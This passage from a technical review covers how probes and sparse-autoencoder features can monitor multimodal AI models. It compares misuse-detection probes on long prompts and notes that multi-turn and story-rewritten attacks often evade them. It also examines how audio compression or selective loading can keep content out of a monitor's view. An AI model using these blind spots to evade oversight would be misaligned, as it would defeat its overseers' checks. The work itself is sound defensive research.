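where $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$. An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more. It first passes each hidden state through a small network to get $y_j$, and then computes

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)\,(v_h^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_{j}\exp(q_h^{\top}y_j)}.$$

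Each of the $H$ heads has one learned vector, $q_h$, that sets the weights and another, $v_h$, that sets the scores. This design reduces dilution but does not remove it. If a remark makes up one token in 300, each of its tokens needs about 300 times the weight of an ordinary token for the remark to receive half of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, each token of a 100-token request would need about 9,000 times the weight.

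The researchers' MultiMax probe drops the weights and takes the highest score for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^{\top}y_j.$$

Their rolling-window probe is a compromise between the two. It computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of $w$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For one head,

$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t}\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\exp(q^{\top}y_j)\,(v^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t}\exp(q^{\top}y_j)}.$$

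The standard version has ten heads and windows of ten tokens. A single odd token is less likely to trigger it than to trigger MultiMax, and tokens outside the window cannot dilute the score. The comparison also included an older design that computes a moving average of linear scores and outputs its highest value. In that average, each token counts half as much as the one after it.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
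|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean and attention probes worked on short prompts but missed almost everything in long ones. MultiMax raised too many false alarms, and the problem was severe with 20 heads. The rolling-window probe avoided both failures. Its false-alarm rate corresponds to about ten of the 812 harmless long prompts, even though it could have raised a false alarm at hundreds of thousands of points in each one.

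Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it took 22 times the resources. The hidden states of prompts with up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team had to build software that moved them in and out. Changing the probe's formula gave nearly the same accuracy with far fewer resources.

Kramár and colleagues then combined the rolling-window probe with a language model in a cascade. With $s$ as the probe's score and two thresholds, the verdict is

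$$\begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2,\\ \text{attack} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2. \end{cases}$$

The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the error bars are wide enough that the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to the language model as 8 percent in the main text and about 3 percent in an appendix. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

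Length was an easier problem for the rolling-window probe than wording. The probe missed 3 percent of the long attacks, 26 percent of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### From long prompts to long recordings

All the tests used text and code, with no sound or video. This includes the additional datasets on which the team tried its probes with Gemma 2, a smaller Google model. The study therefore shows that probes can work on long inputs, but it doesn't show whether they work on speech.

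On length alone, the recorded call is an easy case. Its 15,000 audio tokens are a sixtieth of the average long prompt in the study, and at Qwen3-Omni's rate the call would be under the 10,000-token limit for short attacks. Even an hour of video with sound, at about 342,000 tokens on Gemini's default setting, is shorter than that average prompt. For calls of ordinary length, a developer could train the probe on complete recordings, so it wouldn't have to generalize from short inputs to long ones.

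However, the window needs adjusting for audio. Ten text tokens correspond to about three seconds of speech, which is longer than the whole remark. Ten audio tokens at 25 per second cover 0.4 seconds, which may be too short to contain an intonation. Encoder vectors do include some of the surrounding sound, but a window of 50 tokens would suit this remark better. When a sequence interleaves pictures and sound, ten consecutive tokens may all belong to a single frame, so the window should cover only audio positions and its length should be set in seconds.

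The operator can also see where in the recording the highest-scoring window falls. If the probe fires at minute seven, the operator can send that passage with a little context to a slower monitor, which then has to judge seconds of sound instead of ten minutes. Kramár and colleagues sent complete prompts to their second stage, so sending only the passage would reduce computation further than their method did. Probes can also run during a live call, since the team showed that even an attention probe can update its score token by token without storing earlier hidden states.

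### Matching the length of speech to the length of text

Developers have their own reasons to shorten audio sequences. Ye and colleagues attached a speech encoder to Qwen3-4B, a text model that they left unchanged, and varied the number of speech tokens per second from 50 down to 2.08. They held the information rate at 600 bits per second, so each token carried more bits at lower token rates. When answering spoken questions with speech, the model did best at 4.17 tokens per second, slightly above the rate of text, and also did well at 6.25. It did poorly at 50, although it could still transcribe speech. Below the text rate, it failed because it could not reliably generate such dense tokens. Scores varied by up to a factor of four across the range.

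A second experiment explains why the best rate was not exactly 3.32. The researchers stretched and squeezed ordinary text inputs by interpolating between neighbouring token vectors. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, stayed above 50 percent for lengths between 0.8 and 2.2 times the original and fell sharply at shorter lengths. People speak at different speeds, so a rate that matches the average would leave some utterances too short. These results come from recordings of people reading English aloud and a frozen text model. Models trained on sound, such as the Qwen Omni models, can presumably adapt to longer sequences.

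Kim and colleagues match the lengths of speech and text for each utterance. During training, their adapter outputs as many vectors as the transcript has tokens, so they can train each speech vector to be closer to the text vector at the same position. In use there is no transcript, so a small network estimates the number of vectors from the sound. They measured the similarity between speech and text vectors at the language model's input on a scale from 0 to 1. Four existing models scored between 0.36 and 0.43, and theirs scored 0.64. A version with a fixed rate did about 9 percent worse across four benchmarks.

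Two results suggest that a short token sequence can carry more than a transcript, though neither concerns sarcasm. On questions about features specific to speech, Kim and colleagues' model scored 50.6 with speech as input and 44.1 with text. Ye and colleagues turned their tokens back into sound and compared the voice with the original. Speaker similarity was 0.67 at 25 tokens per second and 0.65 at 4.17.

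### What compression can hide from a monitor

Using fewer tokens reduces storage and false alarms but not dilution, because the remark still makes up the same share of the total. Each token must also represent more sound. Kim and colleagues warn that compression can merge several speech sounds or pieces of words into one token, which makes the result sensitive to hesitations and changes of pace. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni would represent the remark with two vectors. These could hold information about tone, but whether they do depends on what training rewarded.

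Developers usually check compression with measures that would not reveal such a loss. *OmniVinci* (2025) compares ways of compressing audio by word error rate on three speech recognition datasets and by accuracy and speed on a benchmark of long recordings. Word error rate does not measure whether a "yes, go ahead" still sounds sarcastic or sincere. It would be more informative to train one probe for tone on the vectors before compression and another on the vectors after it. If the second probe did much worse, the compression probably removed the tone or made it harder to read.

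Information lost before the language model cannot influence the answer, so a monitor of the language model can miss it without missing anything that affected the answer. But when the monitor detects no sarcasm, the operator may wrongly conclude that nobody was sarcastic. A monitor that also read the encoder's output could distinguish sarcasm that was lost from sarcasm that was never there. Methods that discard tokens partway through the language model raise a different problem, because later positions may already have picked up the content of those tokens.

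The crudest losses happen in the software that prepares the recording. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026), a study of token compression, notes that the Qwen2.5-Omni code it used cuts audio off after five minutes, so a remark at minute seven would never reach the encoder. The study worked around the limit by taking half a second of sound at each sampled video frame and joining the pieces. The code allows at most 768 frames, which would be 0.78 seconds apart in a ten-minute call. About a third of the sound would be missing, and the remark would arrive in fragments. No probe can recover the missing sound, but an operator can check for the loss by comparing the length of the recording with the number of audio tokens.

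Google has gone further by letting the model choose what to load. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, September 2026) announced a mode in which Gemini searches a video and loads only the frames, sound or transcript passages it selects. According to Google's figures, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, questions about hour-long videos use 397,600 tokens each in the standard mode and 47,700 in the new one. If Gemini read only the transcript of minute seven, no hidden state would contain the tone of the remark. The response includes a log entry for each passage the model loads, but in Google's documented example the entries contain only identifiers and signatures. An outside operator could tell from these that the model had loaded something, but not whether it was the sound of minute seven.

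## Sound without natural units: finding and naming features in audio

If the sound of minute seven does reach the language model, the sarcastic remark becomes a few dozen vectors, and a researcher has to work out what they represent. With text, the researcher can start from words, but sound has no such units. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary slices of sound have still found features for vowels, laughter and speaking rate, although the lack of units was a reason to expect them to do badly. Naming a feature correctly has proved harder than finding it.

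### Text tokens and slices of sound

Text tokens can be read, so a researcher can interpret a feature by printing the tokens it fires on, along with the surrounding sentences, and looking for what they share. A language model can do this too, which makes it practical to label dictionaries of thousands of features. Text tokens also recur exactly, so "yes" at minute two of a transcript and "yes" at minute seven enter the model as the same vector.

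A 40-millisecond slice of speech, the length of one token in Qwen2-Audio, usually starts and ends in the middle of a sound because people run their words together. On average, one text token of a transcript corresponds to seven or eight such slices. Each slice combines the vowel with the speaker's voice, the emotion and the background noise. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) add that compression inside the encoder obscures what any single token means, so altering one token and watching the result is less informative than it is for text. Some properties exist only over longer stretches of speech, such as an intonation that spans several syllables or the sarcasm in "yes, go ahead."

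The difference between text and audio is easy to overstate. Written sarcasm also spans many words, and after a few layers the hidden state at any position, in text or audio, reflects its surroundings. The main advantage of text is that researchers can inspect the evidence easily and reliably.

### Discrete codes

The Qwen Omni models take in sound as continuous vectors, whose numbers can have any value. Other systems turn sound into discrete codes. They match each slice of sound to the nearest entry in a learned codebook of perhaps 500 entries and keep only that entry's number. Many speech generators use these codes because a language model can predict the next code just as it predicts the next word. A person can't read the codes as text, though, because each one stands for a region of the encoder's vector space. The same sound can also fall in different regions depending on what surrounds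 it.

Banerjee and Arora (2026), in *PairAlign*, measured how much this matters. They cut recordings of English speech into three-second windows, each starting 100 milliseconds after the last, so that neighbouring windows shared 96.7 percent of their sound. They compared the code strings of neighbours by edit similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=1-\frac{\mathrm{ED}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

where ED is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. A conventional codebook tokenizer produced about 85 codes per window. If codes behaved like letters on a page, the shift would remove about three at the start and add about three at the end, for a similarity of about 0.93. The measured similarity was 0.536, with 43 edits on average.

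The two researchers trained their own tokenizer, PairAlign, to produce the same string for a clean recording and a distorted copy. Its strings vary in length and average about 25 codes per window. Neighbouring strings differed by only 17 edits, but because the strings were shorter, those edits made up a larger share of each one, and the similarity was 0.414.

Both tokenizers learned from 860 hours of audiobooks, and the test did not include codes from larger encoders, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, nearly identical sound received quite different strings of codes, which shows that turning sound into numbered codes is not enough to give it units. Rounding probably increases these differences, because a slight change in a vector can move it across the border between two codebook entries. An autoencoder that works on continuous vectors avoids this rounding problem.

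### Training a dictionary on sound

A sparse autoencoder accepts vectors from sound without any modification. Most recent audio studies use a variant that drops the penalty on active entries and instead keeps the $k$ largest, setting the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e h + b_e).$$

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for every encoder layer of Whisper and of HuBERT, a speech encoder that learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting parts hidden from it. They analysed small versions of both. They trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 6,144 entries, with an average of 50 active per 20-millisecond slice. They shuffled the slices before training, so the autoencoder could not use neighbouring slices. Any context in its features came from the encoder's own attention layers.

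The features they found cover several time scales. Some fire on single phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), some on laughter, sighs or whispering, and two in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark the start and end of speech. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, had already found a feature in the smallest Whisper model that fires at word boundaries even where there is no silence, so the encoder's vectors contain something like gaps that the waveform lacks. Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, also found, without using labels, a small set of HuBERT features that line up with phonetic events. *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) reports that sparse features keep the information needed to tell singing techniques apart. Singing technique is closer to tone of voice than phonemes are.

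Such a dictionary is more dependable at some layers than at others. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recur when they train again from a different random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring if some feature in the second dictionary fired on mostly the same slices. They give detailed figures for HuBERT. On audiobook speech, 7 percent of its features recurred in the first layer, 70 percent in the tenth and 51 percent in the last. On everyday sounds, only 30 percent recurred in the last layer. A developer who builds a monitor on one feature may therefore not find it again after retraining the dictionary.

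Aparin and colleagues left EnCodec out of their analysis because the autoencoder did not work on its vectors. EnCodec is a neural codec, a network that compresses sound so that a decoder can rebuild the waveform. The number of features that ever fired on its vectors was about the same as the number of dimensions in the vectors, which suggested that the autoencoder had not learned a sparse description.

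Paek and colleagues got somewhat further by varying the dictionary size and the penalty. On EnCodec, between 55 and 95 percent of the entries were inactive at a time. Their sparsest dictionary had 16,384 entries, so roughly 800 would be active at once, which is still a lot to read compared with 50 in AudioSAE. Instead of reading entries one by one, they trained linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and brightness from all of them together, using labels from audio analysis software. The pitch classifiers worked well, with 75 to 87 percent accuracy over 66 classes across the three types of audio vectors they tested. This method needs no captions, but it is limited to properties that software can measure, which do not include sarcasm.

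The EnCodec result is weak evidence about omni-modal models, because they mostly take in sound through speech encoders. It also doesn't rule out codecs in general, since Paek and colleagues obtained dictionaries with over 99 percent of entries inactive from another codec, WavTokenizer.

### Recognising a property and erasing it

Ideally, each concept would have its own feature. Aparin and colleagues tested this on recordings of five people saying the letters of the English alphabet. They ranked the features by how well each distinguished the letter A from the other vowels, removed them in that order, and retrained a classifier as they went. After they had removed 1,152 features, or 19 percent, the classifier could barely recognise A. It continued to recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27 percent. The features for A are therefore partly separate from the rest, but there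 are many more of them than in text models, where researchers have erased concepts such as gender or occupation by removing a few tens of features.

The figure of 19 percent depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. Aparin and colleagues distrust this lower figure because a restricted classifier may overlook information that remains. But their unrestricted classifier was numerically unstable because there were more features than training examples.

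Recognition was much easier. When they started with no features and added them back, they needed only the best one or two to tell a vowel from the others. This difference helps monitoring, where the task is to recognise a property, but it complicates experiments that delete the tone of the remark from the model's hidden states to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stayed the same, the remaining features might still have carried the tone.

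*Faithful Is Not Interpretable* compares several audio encoders. In CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with captions, about eight features on average held the evidence for a label, while speech encoders spread it over broader and more mixed sets. The spreading may therefore come as much from how developers train speech encoders as from sound itself. When the researchers corrupted the recordings, Whisper's vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped firing. So if a feature doesn't fire during a phone call, the cause might be a bad line rather than the absence of what the feature normally detects.

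### From a numbered entry to a name

For Qwen2-Audio, Faisal and colleagues automated most of the work of naming features. They scored every clip in their collection for each feature by

$$r = \mu c,$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation over the clip and $c$ is the share of tokens on which it fires. They kept the 5,000 features whose top clips most resembled one another. An audio-language model captioned the four best clips for each feature, and a text model summarised what the captions had in common.

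They included $c$ because one token may be too short to contain a complete sound, so a brief spike is weak evidence of what a feature represents. With $c$, the names matched the reference labels on a test set of everyday sounds with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.60, compared with 0.42 when they ranked clips by mean activation alone. Names for the model's raw neurons, without an autoencoder, scored 0.08. Expert listeners rated how well 50 of the names described the clips, and the average was 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.13 for raw neurons.

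However, the score favours sounds that last. If a feature fires with strength $a$ on a share $c$ of the tokens, then $\mu = ac$ and

$$r = ac^2.$$

One second of laughter in a ten-second clip scores a hundredth of what equally strong laughter would score if it filled the clip. A two-second remark in a ten-minute call would score about a ninety-thousandth of what equally strong speech would score if it filled the call. Anyone applying this method to long recordings would have to cut them into short clips first.

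Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the language model inside CosyVoice3, a speech generator. The language model processes text tokens and 25 speech codes per second in a single sequence. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 entries on about 250 million tokens. For each feature that fired mainly on speech, they cut one-second clips centred on the positions where it fired most strongly, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a one-sentence label. For features that fired on text, Gemini received the surrounding words instead.

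They then tested each label by having Gemini use it alone to separate new examples of the feature from examples of other features. In layer 20, the labels of text features reached an AUROC of 0.92, those of speech features 0.65, and those of features that fired on both 0.56, barely better than guessing. Because the network, layer and dictionary were the same for all three groups, this is an unusually direct measure of how much harder sound is to name. Precise labels for sound were the exception, though one for the consonant /k/ passed the test perfectly.

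The hidden states may have contained the information despite the poor average. Ordinary probes on CosyVoice3 separated laughter from neutral speech almost perfectly from layer 8 onwards, although differences in recording may have helped, since the two sets of clips came from different collections. The average may be poor partly because Gemini has trouble describing one-second clips. Gemini also wrote the labels and scored them, and Koriagin and colleagues point out that a consistent mistake could make the scores too high.

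### A vowel and a sarcastic remark

In the AudioSAE study, Aparin and colleagues joined the slices on which a feature fired into two-second pieces and passed them to a captioning model, which could give features misleading names. One feature fired on the vowel "A". Its slices came from many speakers, so each piece contained many people making the same short sound one after another, and the captioning model tended to mistake this for a conversation between several people. A feature for the syllable "ba" got the name "a man is speaking".

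The captioning model had learned mostly from music and sound effects, and a newer one might do better on "ba". The vowel error has a different cause. The joined piece does contain several voices, so a careful listener who heard nothing else might agree with the wrong name. Playing the model under study a recording of one person saying the vowel, and then one of several people talking without it, would catch the mistake. The feature should fire only on the first recording.

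A feature for sarcasm would be harder still. Faisal and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, the words "I'm fine", which mean different things in a cheerful voice and an angry one. Their steering tests covered emotion and gender but not sarcasm. Suppose a feature in the payment agent fired on sarcastic remarks. Captions of its best clips might read "a woman speaks in a flat voice" and "a man says yes slowly", and the summary would be "slow, flat speech". Listeners would rate that name highly because it describes the clips, but it also describes the speech of a sincere customer who is tired. The remark is sarcastic because its tone doesn't match the words or the situation, and a one-second clip may leave out both the rest of the sentence and what came before it.

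The operator can avoid the naming problem by starting with the property and looking for features that respond to it. Du, Shi and colleagues did this for emotion in a speech generator in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026). They generated the same text in the same voice, once neutrally and once with an emotion, and counted a feature as active if it fired anywhere in the sentence. For anger, they found six features that fired in every angry version and in no neutral one. The same procedure with sarcastic and sincere recordings could find candidate features without any captions, though the recordings would have to differ in nothing else. A plain probe trained on those recordings might work just as well. Aparin and colleagues cite work on text in which sparse features gave no advantage over linear probes on several classification tasks. Automatic naming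 is more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to look for.

### Steering as a check on names

If a feature's name is right, turning the feature up or down should change the output in the way the name predicts. Sadov turned down a feature that seemed to stand for "th", and Whisper's transcript lost several instances of "th". Larger experiments gave these results:

| Model | Features changed | Before | After |
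|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 100 features linked to false speech detections | 37% of non-speech clips detected as speech | 11% |
| CosyVoice3 | Laughter, up | Laughter probability 0.02 | 0.79 |
| CosyVoice3 | Speaker's gender, up or down | Probability of a male voice 0.63 | 0.06 or 0.94 |
| CosyVoice3 | Speech rate, up or down | 4.0 seconds of speech | 2.8 or 10.6 seconds |
| Qwen2-Audio | Happiness, on neutral clips | Not reported | 75% of answers change to happy |
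| Qwen2-Audio | Anger, on happy clips | Not reported | 47% of answers change to angry |

Steering reduced Whisper's false speech detections by 70 percent with little loss of accuracy on ordinary speech, where the word error rate rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. At three times the strength, false detections almost disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4 percent. Aparin and colleagues counted a false detection whenever Whisper's internal probability of "no speech" fell below one half, so the 70 percent figure does not directly measure how often Whisper invented transcripts. On one of the three noise collections, passing the vectors through the autoencoder without steering had already cut false detections from 51 to 36 percent, so steering itself may account for less of the reduction than the 70 percent figure suggests.

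The CosyVoice3 figures show that single features can control audible properties of speech. They are weaker evidence about feature labels in general, because Koriagin and colleagues selected promising features using acoustic measurements of steered samples, rather than sampling labelled features at random. In the Qwen2-Audio experiment, Faisal and colleagues achieved the same changes in at most 13 percent of cases when they used raw neurons.

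Steering does not require a dictionary, either. Du and colleagues compared their six features per emotion with a single direction, the average difference between emotional and neutral hidden states. Twenty listeners rated how well the speech expressed the intended emotion. The six features scored 3.22 out of 5, only slightly above the single direction's 3.10. Six randomly chosen features scored 1.82, so the choice of features clearly mattered.

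### Words and events as alternative units

One could avoid short slices altogether by grouping them into words before the language model processes them. Lu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Speech-Text Transformer*, built language models that do this. Their models combine HuBERT codes, at 25 per second, into patches. In one version, each patch matches a word or part of a word, and silences get patches of their own. In another, every patch contains four codes, or 160 milliseconds, whatever the speaker is saying. They compared the versions on a spoken test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description:

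| Speech units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single codes | 39.0% |
| Frequent code sequences merged, as in text tokenizers | 38.0% |
| Fixed patches of four codes | 44.3% |
| Patches aligned with words | 42.7% |
| Aligned patches early in training, fixed patches later | 45.5% |

Word boundaries helped during training, but the best model did not need them afterwards. Lu and colleagues attribute the lower score of purely aligned patches to their being longer, which means fewer patches and less computation per sentence. Aligned patches also require a separate alignment program whenever the model runs, and that program's mistakes carry over into the patches. The experiment measured accuracy and did not test whether the patches were easier to interpret.

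A researcher can get most of the benefit without rebuilding the model by grouping slices after the autoencoder has processed them. Aparin and colleagues used alignment software to match slices with phonemes, and labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the slices in which the feature was active. On new recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label in 92 percent of Whisper's slices and 89 percent of HuBERT's. This test is lenient because about 50 features are active in each slice and only one has to be right. The same approach works for words, but it needs an accurate transcript, and laughter and intonation do not follow word boundaries. For the recorded call, it would be better to divide the sound by speaker turns and compare a feature's activity in the off-camera remark with its activity in the surrounding turns.

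The case for new units is strongest at this later stage. The autoencoders that found phonemes, laughter and emotion all learned from individual slices, but the researchers had to adapt the stretch of sound over which they collected and judged the evidence. Koriagin and colleagues used a one-second clip, Du and colleagues a sentence, and Faisal and colleagues a whole clip. The right length depends on the property, from a fraction of a second for a consonant to an entire remark for sarcasm. An autoencoder trained on whole words or speech events might find cleaner features, but none of these studies compared one with an autoencoder trained on slices.

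## How video models represent time

A dictionary trained on separate slices of sound can detect a laugh or a vowel because the evidence for each fits in a short stretch of the recording. Some events in video, however, cannot be identified from any single frame. A clip of a door opening shows the door closing when played backwards, even though both versions contain the same frames.

"Temporal understanding" can mean three different abilities, and the door clips help to separate them. One is recognising what individual frames show, such as a door and a hand on its handle. Another is following one thing across frames, so that the door in frame 3 and the door in frame 9 count as the same object. The third is knowing the order of events: the door was shut and then it was open. A method that adds up evidence from separate frames computes

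$$s=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is frame $t$ and $g$ is any scoring function. The sum is the same in both directions. Such a method may be excellent at recognising doors, but it cannot tell opening from closing.

Benchmark scores often mix the three abilities. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* tested models on complete clips, a single repeated frame and shuffled frames. On questions about speed, Qwen3-VL scored 11 points higher with the complete clip than with a single frame, but only 1 point higher than with shuffled frames. On questions about which event came first, having the frames in the right order added 30 points. Even with blank frames, models answered about half of the questions about actions correctly, compared with 29 percent for guessing. A developer who validates a monitor on a "temporal" benchmark may therefore be testing how well it recognises single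 frames.

### Following one thing across frames

Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) studied whether sparse features keep responding to the same object as a clip plays in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They used two vision encoders: DINOv2, which learned from single images, and VideoMAE, which learned from video. Their main clips show hands moving everyday objects. DINOv2 represents each clip as 16 frames of 256 patches, with a vector of 768 numbers per patch. An ordinary sparse autoencoder processed each of these 4,096 patches independently, keeping the 64 largest of 6,144 feature activations and setting the rest to zero.

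The resulting features flicker. A feature for a hand pushing an object may fire in frame 3, disappear in frame 4 and return in frame 6. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this to the hard cut-off. If an entry ranks 64th in one frame and 65th in the next, its value drops to zero even if the picture has barely changed. They measured flicker by the correlation between a feature's activation in one frame and the next (lag-1 autocorrelation), which was 0.435 for the encoder's own vectors and 0.277 for the sparse features.

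To reduce the flicker, they added a contrastive loss to the training objective, an idea that *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had introduced for text. With $z_{t,p}$ as the sparse vector for patch position $p$ in frame $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},z_{t+1,p})/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},z_{t+1,j})/\tau)},$$

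where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar patches. The numerator rewards the autoencoder for using the same features at the same position in the next frame. The denominator penalises similarity to other patches, because otherwise the autoencoder could satisfy the loss by describing every patch identically.

| Features from DINOv2 | Variance explained | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Accuracy at naming the action |
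|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's own vectors | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, best smoothing afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Contrastive loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The contrastive loss alone recovered little. Most of the improvement came from combining it with Matryoshka grouping, which requires the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct each patch reasonably well by itself. The most coherent version was steadier than the encoder's own vectors, but it explained only 28 percent of their variance, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary autoencoder. A monitor that relies on this dictionary would follow objects more reliably but miss more of what the encoder represents. Simple smoothing was not a good alternative,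 because it barely changed the autocorrelation at best and ruined the classifier that named the actions.

Contrastive training also concentrated the useful information in fewer features. When Dokme and Vishwanath set the classifier's ten most important features to zero, accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.9 percent. The same test on the ordinary autoencoder lowered accuracy by one point. A short list of features is easier to inspect, but a monitor built on it would depend heavily on each one. These tests used a classifier attached to an encoder, so they don't show whether a language model uses the same features.

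The method assumes that an object stays in roughly the same place from one frame to the next. It helped less on a second collection of clips with more camera movement. It should suit video calls, which usually have fixed cameras, but software that switches the picture to whoever is speaking would break the assumption at every switch.

Dokme and Vishwanath also found a flaw in the usual score for how interpretable features are. The score uses the encoder under study to measure the similarity among the clips that activate a feature most. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's at most 0.37, which makes the video encoder look far more interpretable. When they measured similarity with CLIP, a separate model trained on images and captions, both scored about 0.68. The original gap largely reflected how each encoder measures similarity. However, CLIP-based scores were nearly the same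 for every dictionary in the study, so CLIP may be too coarse to detect differences between them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) examines event features in V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a clip. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from head-mounted cameras. Half of the clips showed an object changing state, for example in shape or texture. A linear probe on sparse autoencoder features detected the changes with an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.702 for a probe on the encoder's own vectors. The comparison covers one split of the data, and the sparse probe had about sixteen times as many inputs, so the gain may not be due to the autoencoder's dictionary itself.

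Five of the ten features that rose most around the moment of change had a describable pattern, such as a hand shifting its grip on an object. But even for the best of the 16,384 features, the correlation between the time of its peak and the annotated moment of change was only 0.15 in absolute value. Someone monitoring a recording with these features could get some evidence that an object had changed, but could not use a feature's peak to tell when.

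Steady features do not solve the problem of order either. Lag-1 autocorrelation is the same whether a clip runs forward or backward, because the correlation between frames 3 and 4 equals that between frames 4 and 3. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so it produces the same vectors for the opening door and the closing door, in opposite orders. A perfectly coherent dictionary could therefore represent the door throughout both clips without having any feature that distinguishes them.

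### Whether direction survives the encoder and adapter

*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a clip is playing forwards or backwards. The clips showed events that physics or causality allows in only one direction, and people judge them correctly 89.2 percent of the time. The researchers froze several vision encoders and trained a small classifier on the output of each. Accuracy was 85.0 and 88.8 percent with two versions of V-JEPA, and 50.7 percent, about chance, with the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL.

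The Qwen result partly reflects the classifier, which averages the encoder's vectors, weighting each by its content and not its position in the sequence. An encoder that processes frames almost independently will produce nearly the same set of vectors whether the video plays forward or backward, so the classifier can only guess. A language model, by contrast, receives the vectors in order. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), a probe that also received vectors in order, from an encoder that processes frames in pairs, identified the direction 73.1 percent of the time. Still, having the vectors in order was not enough for the complete Qwen2.5-VL, which stayed at 49.3 percent after Han and colleagues fine-tuned it on the task with its encoder frozen.

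Training methods seem to matter a great deal. Accuracy with one version of the InternVideo2 encoder fell from 81.1 percent to 49.5 percent after its developers trained it to match videos with captions. Captions rarely depend on the direction of time, so this training may do little to keep that information readable in the encoder's output. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports that V-JEPA models scored nine times as high as VideoPrism on a measure of how far reversing a clip shifts its meaning, such as from "pushing" to "pulling". The paper attributes such gaps to how each encoder was trained.

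The adapter can also destroy the information. Han and colleagues connected the better InternVideo2 encoder to a language model in several ways. With a Q-Former, which uses a fixed set of learned queries to collect information from all the frames, the model scored near chance. With the same budget of 256 visual tokens, an adapter that kept all 16 time steps and merged neighbouring patches reached 92.0 percent, while an adapter that kept more patches but only four time steps reached 78.8 percent. The adapter in Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni merges squares of neighbouring patches and does not merge time steps, so it resembles the better design.

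These limits are not permanent. The best model Han and colleagues built reached 98.1 percent, well above human performance. Xue, Luo and Grauman had already improved existing models in 2025 (*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*), using reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for interpreting a clip and its reversal differently. Each omni-modal model therefore has to be tested to find out whether it registers the direction of time.

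### How the language model assembles an order

When frames look clearly different, such as a shut door and an open one, a language model can work out their order from the sequence it receives. *Map the Flow* used attention knockout to find where this happens. It fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT, a model for still images, on questions about videos, with eight frames per clip. Then, in the first half of the network, it blocked each frame from drawing on earlier ones. Accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly fell by 18 to 61 points, depending on the task. In one case, the model's description changed from a person standing up to a person sitting on a chair. A similar block had little effect on the original image model on most tasks, so video training had taught the network to compare frames.

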